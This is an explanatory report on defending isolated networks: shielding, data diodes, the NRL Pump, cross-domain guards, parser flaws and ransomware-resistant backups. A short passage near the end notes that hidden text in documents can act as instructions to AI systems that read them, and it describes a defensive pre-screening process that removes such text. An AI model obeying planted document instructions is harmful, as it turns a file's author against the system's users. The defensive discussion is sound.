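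An attacker might overcome that second defence, faint noise, by training the network on noisy images. When the same researchers tested unfamiliar fonts in simulations, the error rate rose from about 30% to 49%, but a little extra training brought it back to 30%. Faint noise is therefore a poor substitute for shielding against a capable attacker.

### Microphones and phones

Equipment also leaks information through sound. NSA found that microphones, probably planted to record conversations, could pick up cipher machines clearly enough for analysts to exploit the noise. Searchers discovered more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow in 1964. Soundproof tiles made the machines' noise easier to analyze because they reduced echoes. Outside the room, even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording.

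Banning phones hinders covert channels and also keeps out the microphones that a remote attacker could most easily control. A phone's radio is less useful for reading screens, because apps do not normally have access to raw radio signals like the 50-megahertz-wide band that Kuhn's receiver captured. Against a remote attacker, a phone ban may therefore protect a site more than thicker shielding would.

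### Which measures also stop covert channels

Shielding and distance work against radio covert channels as well as compromising emanations, but malware can produce a stronger or better-coded signal than uninfected equipment does.

The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026) reports that malware at Shandong University sent data by radio as far as 208 metres and, in a separate test, at up to 8.1 megabits a second. At that peak rate a terabyte would take about 11 days, while the fastest channel in the previous section's table would need centuries. In free space, sixty decibels of shielding would cut the 208-metre range to about 21 centimetres. Kuhn noted that signals sent by malware might be an exception to his limits, because careful coding might help a listener more than averaging a picture does.

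Power filters can block the fast signals that malware sends by varying a computer's workload, but slower signals may get through. Radio shielding may also do little against low-frequency magnetic fields, which Kuhn left out of his calculation. The magnetic fields from Bell's wartime mixer reached only about 30 feet but were virtually impossible to suppress, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology.

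Light escapes through uncovered windows. *Physically-Guided Optical Inversion Enable Non-Contact Side-Channel Attack on Isolated Screens* (2026) uses a neural network to optically reconstruct screen images, including password-entry pages. A windowless room prevents observers outside from seeing this light or any messages that malware sends by flashing an indicator light.

Shielding does not stop a heat channel between two computers if both are inside the shield. The channel in Guri's experiments worked at up to 40 centimetres, so red/black separation would stop it if the rules kept secret and unclassified computers on different desks.

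## Data diodes and what a one-way link guarantees

A data diode omits the hardware that would send a signal back. Shielding and distance, by contrast, only weaken a signal, so a listener with a better antenna or software can recover some of it. In the usual diode design, an optical fibre connects a light source on one side to a light detector on the other. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes an early link of this kind. Curt Nilsen, a manager there, wanted people on both classified and unclassified systems to have access to unclassified arms-control data.

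Ordinary network equipment contains most of what a data diode needs. Fibre-optic transceivers usually have a separate transmitter and receiver, so two fibres connect each pair, one for each direction. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, built a diode for Australia's defence research organisation by leaving out one fibre, and called the missing cable the essential part of the device. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, bought the parts for about $70, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

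Many transceivers transmit only when their own receiver detects light. If that light came from the receiving side of the link, malware there could send data backwards by switching it on and off. Stevens therefore supplied the light from a third transceiver on the sending side, while Story and den Besten fed some of the sender's own light back into its receiver.

### Sending data without replies

Most network traffic uses TCP, a protocol that needs replies. Two computers exchange three messages to open a connection, and the receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives. If an acknowledgement is missing, the sender resends the data. The opening message can pass through a diode but the answer cannot return, so the connection never opens.

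A unidirectional gateway solves this with a proxy on each side, a program that stands in for the computer at the other end. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains that the two proxies imitate the missing half of the conversation. The sending proxy completes the opening exchange and acknowledges the data itself, then sends the data through the diode using a protocol that needs no replies. The receiving proxy opens a new connection to the real destination and keeps any answers on its own side. Gateways can also maintain a copy of a plant's database on the office network, so staff there can query the copy without sending anything to the plant.

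An acknowledgement from the sending proxy shows only that the data reached the proxy. If data is lost after that, the original sender receives no notice, so the gateway has to send enough extra data for the receiver to recover it.

Suppose a file fills 1,000 packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and each packet has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost. The chance that all of them arrive is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the gateway sends every packet twice, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in a million.

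Error-correcting codes let the receiver recover lost packets without the sender repeating all the data. The simplest kind adds one repair packet to every ten data packets. Each bit of the repair packet records whether the matching bits of the ten contain an odd or even number of ones, so the receiver can reconstruct any one missing packet from the others. More elaborate codes can recover two or more missing packets.

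| Method | Extra data sent | Chance that the whole file arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Every packet once | None | 37% |
| Every packet twice | 100% | 99.9% |
| One repair packet for every ten | 10% | 99.5% |
| Two repair packets for every ten | 20% | 99.998% |

Real losses are not independent. When Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their diode, 99.99% of the packet loss they measured on Linux occurred because the receiving program read packets too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Such losses come in clusters, and a cluster of five would defeat every method in the table that relies on repair packets. It would also defeat repetition if the two copies of each packet travelled one after the other.

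Story and den Besten wrote a program that sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again. With three packets, it would send A, B, C, A, B, C, so losing any three in a row still leaves one copy of each. The program delivered a one-gigabit file intact in all 10,000 trials at each speed they tested. Netcat, a common networking tool with no protection against loss, succeeded in 93.89% of trials. A third program, lidi, failed in 0.7% of trials when it added 2% repair data and in none when it added 50%.

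Even after ten thousand successes, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a site sending one such file a minute would lose more than 150 a year. The receiver can detect a damaged file by checking its hash, but it can't send a request for another copy. In Stevens's prototype, each message had a serial number, and a program listed the missing messages so that a person could have the sending side retransmit them.

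### The NRL Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) tried to keep the acknowledgements. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) argued that sending messages from a less secret network to a more secret one is unreliable without acknowledgements, but that acknowledgements can make it insecure.

Even an empty acknowledgement can leak a secret through its timing. Suppose malware on the secret network can make each acknowledgement arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Let N(k) be the number of different sequences of delays that add up to k milliseconds. Every sequence ends with a delay of 1 or 2 milliseconds, so

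**N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2).**

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor approaching (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, at each step. The capacity of the channel is the base-2 logarithm of that factor:

**C = log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69 bits per millisecond.**

In an example from *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996), malware sending nearly 700 bits a second could leak a 256-bit key in under half a second.

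The Pump is a device between the two networks that stores each message in a buffer and acknowledges it after a random delay. The average delay matches the time the secret network has recently taken to accept messages. The sender gets confirmation that its message has been stored and can slow down when the receiver falls behind, neither of which is possible with a diode. Malware on the secret network can't choose the delay of each acknowledgement, but it can still leak data slowly by changing how quickly it accepts messages on average.

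Shannon's limit on channel capacity applies to every attacker, so a correct analysis of the Pump would hold against even a very intelligent one. But the Pump's capacity is above zero, and the analysis assumes that its software works as designed. Stevens described the diode as the extreme case of a pump, one with no acknowledgements, and expected a pump to be significantly harder to evaluate than a diode. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005), in *The Pump*, report that the project did run into manufacturing and certification difficulties.

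### Keeping commands out or secrets in

Plants use outbound-only diodes to keep commands out, and Australia's OPAL research reactor has one. Experiments using instruments attached to the reactor need data from its control system, but the operator restricts what can enter that system because it contributes to nuclear safety. Gleeson and Donovan explain in *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode* that the operator installed an optical diode between the control system and instrument networks while commissioning the reactor.

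An inbound-only diode protects secrets even if an attacker has taken over every computer on the secret network. If the Pentagon had moved files into its classified networks through such a diode in 2008, Agent.BTZ might still have entered in one of the files, but no drive would have carried the worm's log back to a connected computer.

The two deployments correspond to formal security models from the 1970s. The Bell–LaPadula model forbids any flow of information from a more secret system to a less secret one, and the Biba model forbids any flow from a less trusted system to a more trusted one. A diode enforces either rule only on its own link, so an outbound diode at Natanz would not have stopped contractors from carrying Stuxnet in on their laptops.

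### The guarantee and its premises

This link guarantees that no information crosses from the detector's side to the source's side, whatever the attacker knows. A firewall decides in software what to let through, so an attacker may find an input that it wrongly allows or a flaw that lets them rewrite its rules. A diode makes no such decision. It carries no signal in the backward direction, so S = 0 in Shannon's formula and the backward capacity is zero, regardless of the encoding or computing power used.

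This reasoning assumes the reverse signal is exactly zero. If the hardware leaks even slightly, the capacity is small but positive, and an attacker can use more of it with better coding. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the parts cannot work in reverse.

Some optical parts can both emit and detect light. A light-emitting diode (LED) produces a small current when light falls on it, and engineers have built links in which a single LED at each end alternates between sending and receiving. Data could flow backwards through a data diode this way only if the detector could also emit light and the sending side had a circuit to measure the current. Malware can misuse an existing circuit but cannot add one. Stevens excluded transceivers that use the same optical part and a single fibre for both directions.

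Copper cables are riskier than fibre because, as Gleeson and Donovan point out, modern network chips can swap the wires they use for sending and receiving, and the swap isn't visible at the socket. Gleeson and Donovan also opened a fibre transceiver and found that the light source and detector were visibly separate, each with its own circuitry. There seems to be no published demonstration of data crossing a properly built optical diode backwards, but this is only moderately reassuring because there seems to be little published research into whether it can be done.

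The device also has to match its design. Stevens argued that anyone could confirm the direction of his diode by looking at the cables. This works when the parts are ordinary and visible, but a buyer cannot see into a sealed box, and someone could have hidden a transmitter in it before delivery. Some vendors do not claim that their products have a physical barrier. *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal*, a paper from the diode vendor Owl, includes designs in which software or a pair of firewalls enforces the one-way rule. The names are little help to a buyer. NIST's glossary entry *unidirectional gateway* requires hardware that physically cannot send anything back, but NIST's *Data Diode* treats the two terms as synonyms and does not mention how the device enforces the direction.

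Even a perfect diode can't guarantee one-way flow if another path connects the two sides. Its two proxies may share a rack, a power supply or a management network. In a shared rack, they could be close enough to communicate through Guri's heat channel. Gleeson and Donovan advise powering the extra transceiver from the sending side, in case a shared supply creates a second channel.

The list of missing messages in Stevens's prototype could also leak data. If the list comes from a secret network, malware there could falsify it. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten messages out of a thousand to report as missing, so each list could carry about 78 bits. Four lists would be enough to leak a 256-bit key if the attacker could see which messages the sender resent. A site can prevent this by having the sender repeat every message on a fixed schedule.

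Maintenance can undo a diode built from ordinary transceivers, because plugging in the missing fibre restores a normal two-way link. A technician might do this while looking for a fault, and nobody would have reason to complain because the network would work better than before. Staff soon notice a diode installed backwards, by contrast, because their data stops arriving. A purpose-built receiving unit that contains no transmitter is safer because an extra cable cannot make the link two-way.

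Greater intelligence does not help an attacker against a link that meets all these conditions, but it may help the attacker persuade a technician to break one of them.

### Certification and regulatory use

The strongest independent evidence about particular products comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories check a product against written security claims. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a higher level means that the evaluators checked the claims more rigorously, not that the claims cover more. At EAL7 the developer must describe the design in formal, mathematical terms, which is practical only for simple products.

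Fox Crypto (2023) describes the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode as a one-way optical connection from one network to another. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, certified the device at EAL7 with two additions, for the documentation of its design and the handling of flaws. Arbit, another manufacturer, acknowledges that its EAL7+ certificate applies to the hardware platform. Such a certificate is good evidence that a device can carry data in only one direction, but it does not cover the proxies or how a customer has connected the cables.

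Governments do not automatically accept each other's EAL7 certificates. The worldwide recognition agreement covers components only up to EAL2, and the European one only up to EAL4, according to an earlier TÜV Rheinland certificate for the same Fox device. A country that wants EAL7 assurance may therefore have to review the evidence itself.

Nuclear operators are among the main users of data diodes. Story and den Besten found the devices mentioned frequently in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's documents on power plants. According to Gleeson and Donovan, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency strongly encourages operators to allow no inward network data flow to their most critical systems. This suggests that nuclear authorities trust the principle of one-way flow, but none of these documents reports a test for reverse leakage.

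Waterfall, which sells unidirectional gateways, says a North American electricity grid standard exempts sites that use them from 37 requirements. Exemptions make sense for controls that only limit what enters through the gateway, but they would be harder to justify for controls on USB drives or visiting laptops, which the gateway does not affect.

### What travels in the permitted direction

A diode carries malware in its permitted direction as readily as any other data. A thief could also use an outbound diode to steal data from a plant, but would need malware inside the plant and control of a computer on the receiving side. At a gigabit a second, a terabyte would leave in a little over two hours.

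Gleeson and Donovan showed how an attacker could combine an outbound diode with a separate inbound channel. They built a small device that could be hidden inside a computer on the protected side and receive instructions over the mobile phone network. Replies could leave through the diode, so the attacker had two-way communication even though the diode worked as designed. In their scenario, someone intercepts the computer on its way to the site and installs the device. A remote attacker would need physical access or a different way in.

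The proxies are ordinary programs and can have flaws. NVD's *CVE-2022-47526*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in version 3.4.3 of DataDiode, a product from Fox-IT, a Dutch company related to Fox Crypto. A remote attacker could write files to locations that should have been off limits and use them to run code on the receiving computer, without any action by a user. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), in the vulnerability listing of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

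How much such a flaw matters depends on which way the diode points. On an inbound link, the receiving computer belongs to the secret network, so an attacker could get code into the network the site wants to protect. On an outbound link, it belongs to the office network, and the attacker still can't reach the plant behind the diode. NVD's *CVE-2024-6445* records a flaw of the same type in DataFlowX's DataDiodeX, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024) rates it 7.5. Neither flaw is described as letting data flow backwards.

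A more intelligent attacker would probably find more flaws like these. The attacker could study a copy of the software elsewhere and prepare an attack that needs no reply, as long as the site uses the same version and settings. Simpler proxies give an attacker less to study. Story and den Besten's program has 1,887 lines of code and relies only on the standard library. Lidi has 3,592 lines, plus 887,355 in the third-party components it relies on.

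### Two diodes in opposite directions

Many sites eventually want data to flow in both directions. A head office that receives a plant's readings may want to send back new production targets, and an analyst on a secret network may want to request a document from outside. Vendors therefore sell "bidirectional" products that contain two one-way links pointing in opposite directions. Even if each link is strictly one-way, together they form a two-way path, so the hardware no longer guarantees that commands stay out or secrets stay in.

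A site can end up with diodes running in opposite directions by accident when different departments each install one. If one carries readings out of a plant and another, installed years later, brings updates in, an attacker may be able to use the pair for two-way communication. A site therefore has to check the direction of every link to the network, not just the certificate for each device.

Some gateways have a single link whose direction can be physically reversed, for instance to let updates in once a day. Data can then travel both ways within a day, though only one way at a time. Malware could send out a report, wait for the reversal and receive new instructions. Daily reversals would allow up to 365 such exchanges a year, compared with about 52 for a USB drive carried across once a week.

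Paired diodes can still be safer than an ordinary connection. Outside computers cannot open a normal TCP connection through them, so an intruder cannot log in directly to a machine on the other side. The designer can also restrict each direction to a few simple kinds of message, such as a production target between two fixed limits. But software has to enforce those restrictions, so the protection again depends on whether an attacker can find a harmful message that passes the checks.

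## Guards that inspect what crosses

It is easy to check that a production target lies between two fixed limits, but many sites also want to exchange reports, images and spreadsheets. For these they can use a cross-domain guard, which inspects the content of the data. It might therefore stop malware that would pass through a data diode, which restricts only the direction of data.

A guard controls what each message or file may contain, whereas a typical firewall controls which computers may connect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) recommends that guards block everything by default and let through only data that fits predefined rules. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a set of slides from the US Defense Department (Adam, 2024), includes fewer infections and leaks through removable media in its list of benefits. A guard can replace the USB stick, and it applies the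 same checks to every file, whereas an employee in a hurry may skip some.

### A report on its way in and out

Suppose a contractor sends a PDF report to an engineer on a secret network. The guard first terminates the contractor's connection and extracts the file, as the proxies of a unidirectional gateway do. It later opens a new connection on the other side, so malformed network traffic from the contractor never reaches the secret network.

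Next, the guard parses the file, which means it reads the bytes and works out their structure, such as where each page, font and image begins. The guard compares this structure with a strict description of what it may accept, and rejects the file if anything does not fit. If the file contains other files, the guard should extract each one and check it separately.

The guard then rebuilds the report by copying the permitted text and pictures into a new file, leaving out scripts, attachments and other active parts. Vendors call this content disarm and reconstruction. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes ImSan, a simple tool of this kind for polyglots. These are files valid in more than one format, such as a picture that is also a working archive of programs. ImSan opens the picture and writes only the image to a new file, which removes anything hidden before it, after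 it or in its comments. It handles 21 image formats. Its developers did not test commercial products or look for ways round them.

The new file gets a label stating how sensitive it is. Labels matter most when the engineer sends a marked-up copy back, because the guard blocks it if the contractor's network isn't allowed to hold information that sensitive. This check catches honest mistakes, but an insider or malware can apply a false label.

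Some sites therefore require a person who knows the subject to approve each outgoing document. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as documents become longer or more frequent. Even security agencies leave hidden data in files they publish. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) examined 39,664 PDFs that these agencies had put online. The agencies had sanitised 24% of them, and only 8% reached the study's highest level of sanitisation.

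If the report passes every check, the guard delivers the new file. If it fails one, the guard should not return any useful information about the reason to an outside sender. This deprives an attacker of feedback, although an attacker who obtains a copy of the guard's software can experiment on the copy instead.

### How a check becomes a way in

Most of these steps depend on parsers, which are programs that handle files from possible attackers. A common flaw is copying more data into memory than the parser has set aside space for. If a file's stated size is 1,000 bytes but its contents take up 5,000, a parser that doesn't check the actual size sets aside 1,000 bytes and copies in all 5,000, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. If the overwritten data controls what the program does next, the attacker may be able to make the parser run code hidden in the file. The attacker then controls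 part of the guard, which is connected to both networks.

Ormandy (2016), a security researcher at Google, found a flaw of this kind in the engine behind Symantec's and Norton's antivirus products. The engine scanned incoming files automatically and with the highest privileges, so an attacker could exploit the flaw by emailing the victim a file, even if the victim never opened it. Symantec was also using open-source code that it had not updated for at least seven years, and dozens of publicly known flaws in that code affected its products.

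In December 2023, attackers exploited a similar weakness in the email security gateway made by Barracuda Networks. The gateway's virus scanner used an open-source library to read spreadsheets, and a flaw in the library let attackers install malware on the gateway by emailing a specially made Excel file. WA SOC's *Barracuda ESG Appliance Vulnerability* (2023), an alert from Western Australia, reports that Barracuda and the security company Mandiant attributed the attack to a group linked to China. According to Computer Weekly, the group had already exploited another flaw in the same gateway that year. Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868* records that Barracuda and the FBI recommended replacing the devices after the earlier attack.

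None of these products is a cross-domain guard, and there seems to be no public account of an attacker entering an isolated network through a flaw in a guard. This is only slightly reassuring, because the owners of such networks would rarely disclose a breach. Guards have to parse many of the same complicated formats, and some probably use the same open-source libraries.

Designers can use several filters so that a flaw in one is not enough to let harmful data through. *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, a control from NIST's security catalogue reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires independent filters for each type of data, such as two JPEG filters with code from different vendors. A related control, *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines*, also on myctrl.tools, puts the filters in a single line so that no file can skip one.

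If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of defeating each of two filters, the chance of defeating both is 1%. For an attacker with an independent 50% chance against each, it is 25%. The better attacker is five times as likely to defeat one filter, but 25 times as likely to defeat both. Extra filters still help against a more capable attacker, but much less.

One-way hardware limits what an attacker can do after defeating the filters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends physically separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, each with its own one-way control. An attacker who takes over the incoming filters can still send malware in but cannot get data out along the same path.

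### AI systems that find flaws

The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) assumes attackers can develop or obtain attacks on flaws no vendor has patched, and can combine several of these attacks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports the NCSC's warning that AI accelerates cyber risks.

AI systems already find flaws in the kind of software that guards need. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, including some in Ghostscript, which processes PDFs, and in a library for GIF images. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but the total suggests that finding parser flaws no longer depends on a small number of human specialists.

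People usually reply that defenders can use the same tools first. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in a competition that ended in August 2025. The finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

If a guard's developer tests it before release with the same tool attackers use, the attackers may find few new flaws with that tool. But fixes for flaws discovered later have to reach guards already in use. Adam explains that changes to a US government guard must undergo laboratory security testing, so attackers may have time to exploit a flaw after the developer has fixed it.

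The reply also assumes that both sides have equally good tools, but a more intelligent attacker may find flaws that the defender's tools miss. Suppose a parser has 20 exploitable flaws, and the developer's tools have an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that the tools miss at least one is about 88%. Starting with fewer flaws helps against every attacker, and the most reliable way to do that is to give the parser less to do.

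### A sensor record and a PDF

A plant might send its readings through a guard as records of exactly seven bytes:

| Field | Size | Allowed values | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record type | 1 byte | 1 | 256 |
| Sensor number | 1 byte | 1 to 40 | 256 |
| Temperature, in tenths of a degree | 2 bytes | 0 to 1,500 | 65,536 |
| Pressure, in kilopascals | 2 bytes | 0 to 2,000 | 65,536 |
| Valve status | 1 byte | 0 to 3 | 256 |

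A tester can try every possible value of every field in 131,840 tests, which a computer can finish in about a second. The check on each field doesn't depend on the other fields, so the tester doesn't have to try all of the roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ possible records. Every record has the same length, so an attacker cannot exploit the parser by stating a false length.

Nobody can test a PDF checker this way. The PDF standard runs to about a thousand pages, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible files of just 1,000 bytes. Testing each part separately doesn't solve the problem, because the parts of a PDF refer to one another and can contain fonts and images with complicated formats of their own.

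Attackers can run computations of their own through a file format that has no scripts. In 2021 Google researchers analysed an attack on iPhones that used a PDF disguised as a GIF. The attackers exploited a flaw in the software that decodes an old image format, then combined more than 70,000 of the format's operations into a small working computer. A guard that only removed scripts from PDFs would not have stopped this attack.

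A site can instead convert each page of a document into a grid of pixel values before the final check. One computer does the difficult parsing, and a separate checker confirms that the output is a grid of the right size. An attacker who takes over the first computer can still get only valid grids past the checker. But the recipient can no longer search or edit the document's text.

### Proofs and fixed circuits

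Language-theoretic security is a research programme that applies the mathematics of grammars to parsers, with founding papers from about 2011. Its proponents argue that software should check an entire input against an exact grammar before acting on any of it. They favour simple grammars because, for sufficiently complicated ones, no program can always determine whether two parsers accept the same inputs. This matters to a guard because the user's PDF viewer may interpret a file differently from the guard and display or run something the guard never inspected.

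*RecordFlux* (2019) points out that parsing flaws occur at every level of communication, from Bluetooth to file sharing, and criticises programs that mix parsing with other processing. It describes a language for specifying message formats exactly and a way to generate parsers that can be shown to be free of runtime errors. DARPA's SafeDocs programme, launched in 2018, worked on more complicated formats such as PDF, partly by looking for simpler, safer subsets.

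If a proof rules out a kind of flaw, even a very intelligent attacker cannot find one. But a proof covers only the verified parts of a system. *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that it translates programs correctly. In an early version, other researchers found bugs only in the parser, which the developers had not yet verified.

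Some guards perform their checks in fixed hardware logic. A circuit that only compares a number with a fixed limit, such as 1,500, runs no program, so a malicious record cannot make it run a different one. Becrypt (2026), a vendor, describes a hardware module that accepts only well-formed XML, a common text format for structured data. This keeps malformed messages from reaching and exploiting the XML parser behind it. A second stage checks whether each message makes sense for the application that will receive it.

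Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) claims that no software flaw can undermine the control that the company's own hardware device imposes. This is plausible for the control itself, but the circuit could still contain a design error. Many such devices also use reconfigurable chips, so an attacker who gained access to the configuration could remove the control.

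The US government requires some of these measures under Raise the Bar, a strategy led by the NSA. The strategy covers all guards that protect US classified information or that companies sell for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* says one of the main requirements is that all data to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross a hardware-enforced one-way link.

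According to Green Hills Software, the NSA first published the requirements in 2018, and since January 2022 a White House memorandum has made agencies report their progress towards meeting them. This suggests that some older guards did not yet comply. Adam says the requirements change every year to address new threats, and that developing a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

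Laboratory testing is also thorough and slow. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* reports that a US Air Force guard joined the list of approved products after months of assessment. The NSA keeps the detailed requirements on a restricted site, so outsiders cannot judge how well the tests would detect an unfamiliar attack.

### What valid data can still do

Even a perfect parser can check only that data has the right form. A reading of 80 degrees is well-formed even if the tank is at 140, so malware in the plant could keep reporting 80 while the tank overheats. An incoming report can be a valid PDF and still contain an instruction for an engineer to open the wrong valve.

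AI systems that read documents create a further risk, because text in a document can act as an instruction to the system. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a process that removes white-on-white and zero-size text from manuscripts before an AI system reads them, and flags files whose text does not match the visible page. These checks can catch hidden instructions, but not misleading ones in visible text.

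Valid data can also carry secrets out. The seven-byte record has about 480 million valid versions, so malware could encode almost 29 bits in each record. Changing only the last digit of the temperature would attract less attention but carry only about 3.3 bits per record. A 256-bit key would then take 78 records, or a little over a minute at one record a second.

The guard could slow the leak by rounding temperatures to whole degrees and sending one record a minute. If the malware then hid one bit in each record by choosing between neighbouring temperatures, leaking the key would take more than four hours. Documents and pictures have far more room for hidden data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls the methods for hiding data in them effectively unlimited, and concludes that a guard handling complex data can slow leakage but is unlikely to eliminate it.

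A guard therefore offers a different kind of guarantee from a one-way link. A properly built link carries nothing backwards, whatever the data means, so its guarantee covers even messages that nobody has thought of. A guard could match that only if its designers knew in advance which messages are harmful. They can prove that it rejects every malformed seven-byte record, but whether a valid record does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

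## Offline and immutable backups

If malware gets past a guard or arrives on a drive and wipes a network, the site can still recover its files from a copy the malware did not reach. An offline backup is a copy on a disk or tape that staff disconnect after copying. Malware cannot erase the backup while it is disconnected, but staff bridge this air gap whenever they add new data.

An immutable backup is a copy that nobody can alter or delete for a set period, though it may remain connected. The storage system usually enforces this by refusing requests to change the copy until the period ends. Software makes that decision, so an attacker may find a way round it, as with a firewall. A write-once disc on a shelf is both offline and immutable.

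### One surviving server

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped most of the Windows computers at Maersk, the Danish shipping company. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), Russian military hackers had taken over the update servers of a Ukrainian accounting program that Maersk had installed on a single computer in Odessa. NotPetya spread from there by exploiting a Windows flaw and using passwords it found in computers' memory. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data because no decryption key existed.

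Maersk's staff found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old. They found no backups of the domain controllers, which record a network's users and machines and control who can use what. The other servers depend on these records, so the staff could make little progress without them.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to one another so that each could replace any other. This protects very well against ordinary breakdowns. If each controller had an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of all 150 failing on the same day would be 1 in 10³⁰⁰. But one worm could reach all the connected controllers, so their failures were not independent.

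The only controller to survive was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Sending its several hundred gigabytes of data to the recovery centre in England over the office's slow connection would have taken days. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

Adam Banks, Maersk's former head of information security, gives a different account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), in which the server was in Lagos and the company jet collected the drive. The handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. In both accounts, a power cut saved the only copy, which Banks estimates shortened the recovery by up to four weeks.

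The recovery was still slow. Maersk's chairman said the company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but WIRED reports that some staff worked day and night for close to two months. Banks says the business needed three months to get fully back online. The chairman put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, and Banks puts it at $700 million. Regularly copying one controller to a disk and then unplugging the disk would have given Maersk the same protection without relying on luck.

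### How often attackers reach the backups

The most widely quoted figures come from the security company Sophos. *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan*, an article by the vendor Elastio, reports that 94% of ransomware victims told Sophos that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and that 57% of these attempts succeeded. This implies that attackers compromised the backups of about 54% of victims. Bocada's *In A Ransomware Attack, Your Backups Are The Target* attributes the 94% to a survey of 2,974 victims by the research agency Vanson Bourne. Sophos's 2024 survey had the same sample size, so the figures are probably more than two years old.

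Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), for which Vanson Bourne surveyed 2,158 victims early in the year, reports that 66% of organisations whose data was encrypted used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier. It also reports that 48% paid a ransom and got data back, so some organisations did both. It has no newer figure for attacks on backups.

Japanese police report much lower rates of recovery from backups. In a leaflet citing Japan's National Police Agency, Saitama Prefectural Police report that about 95% of corporate victims in the first half of 2025 had backups, but only about 15% managed to restore their data. The main reason was that the attackers had encrypted the backups too. The force's figures for 2024 are about 90% and 26%. Sophos counts any use of backups, even if it recovered only some of the data, which may explain part of the difference.

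*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, ransomware groups systematically attacked backup systems, and some deleted backups from cloud storage.

In August 2025, attackers logged in to the Nevada state government's backup server and deleted its backup volumes before starting the ransomware, according to the state's after-action report. Nevada still refused to pay, restored its services within four weeks and recovered about 90% of the affected data, according to *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025). Specialists can sometimes recover the contents of a deleted volume, because deletion often removes only the record of where the data is, but a disconnected backup disk would have been a more dependable source.

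### How a backup can fail

An offline disk is vulnerable while staff are copying to it. A disk connected for two hours a week is exposed 1.2% of the time, so a worm that strikes at a random moment will probably miss it. But an intruder already on the network can wait for the next copying session. If a site uses four disks in turn, one each week, the intruder has to stay hidden for about four weeks to reach them all.

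Malware designed to stay hidden could encrypt data on its way to each backup disk and decrypt it whenever someone on the infected network reads it back. Staff might notice an erased disk, but these backups would seem to work until the attacker removed the key. Staff can detect the encryption by restoring a copy on a clean computer that has never been connected to the network.

A site could also send its backups through a data diode to a separate store, which malware on the main network could never read. Harmful files could still get through, so the program that receives the backups must not be able to overwrite old copies.

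Stolen administrator rights are the main danger to backups that stay connected. An attacker with the right password can delete backups using the backup program's own delete command, without exploiting a software flaw. Kutscher recommends immutable storage and keeping backup systems separate from the company's main user account system, so that a password stolen from one does not work on the other.

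Some immutable storage lets a sufficiently privileged administrator lift the lock on a backup. Other products do not, but an attacker who controls the storage system's clock may be able to set it forward until the lock expires, and one who controls the underlying machine may be able to wipe its disks. The research firm Omdia uses "absolute immutability" for storage where even a highly privileged administrator cannot change or delete a copy. *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 93% of technology leaders in Omdia's survey called this critical, but only 16% said they had it. Omdia conducted the study with Object First, which sells such storage and so benefits from the impression that most companies lack it.

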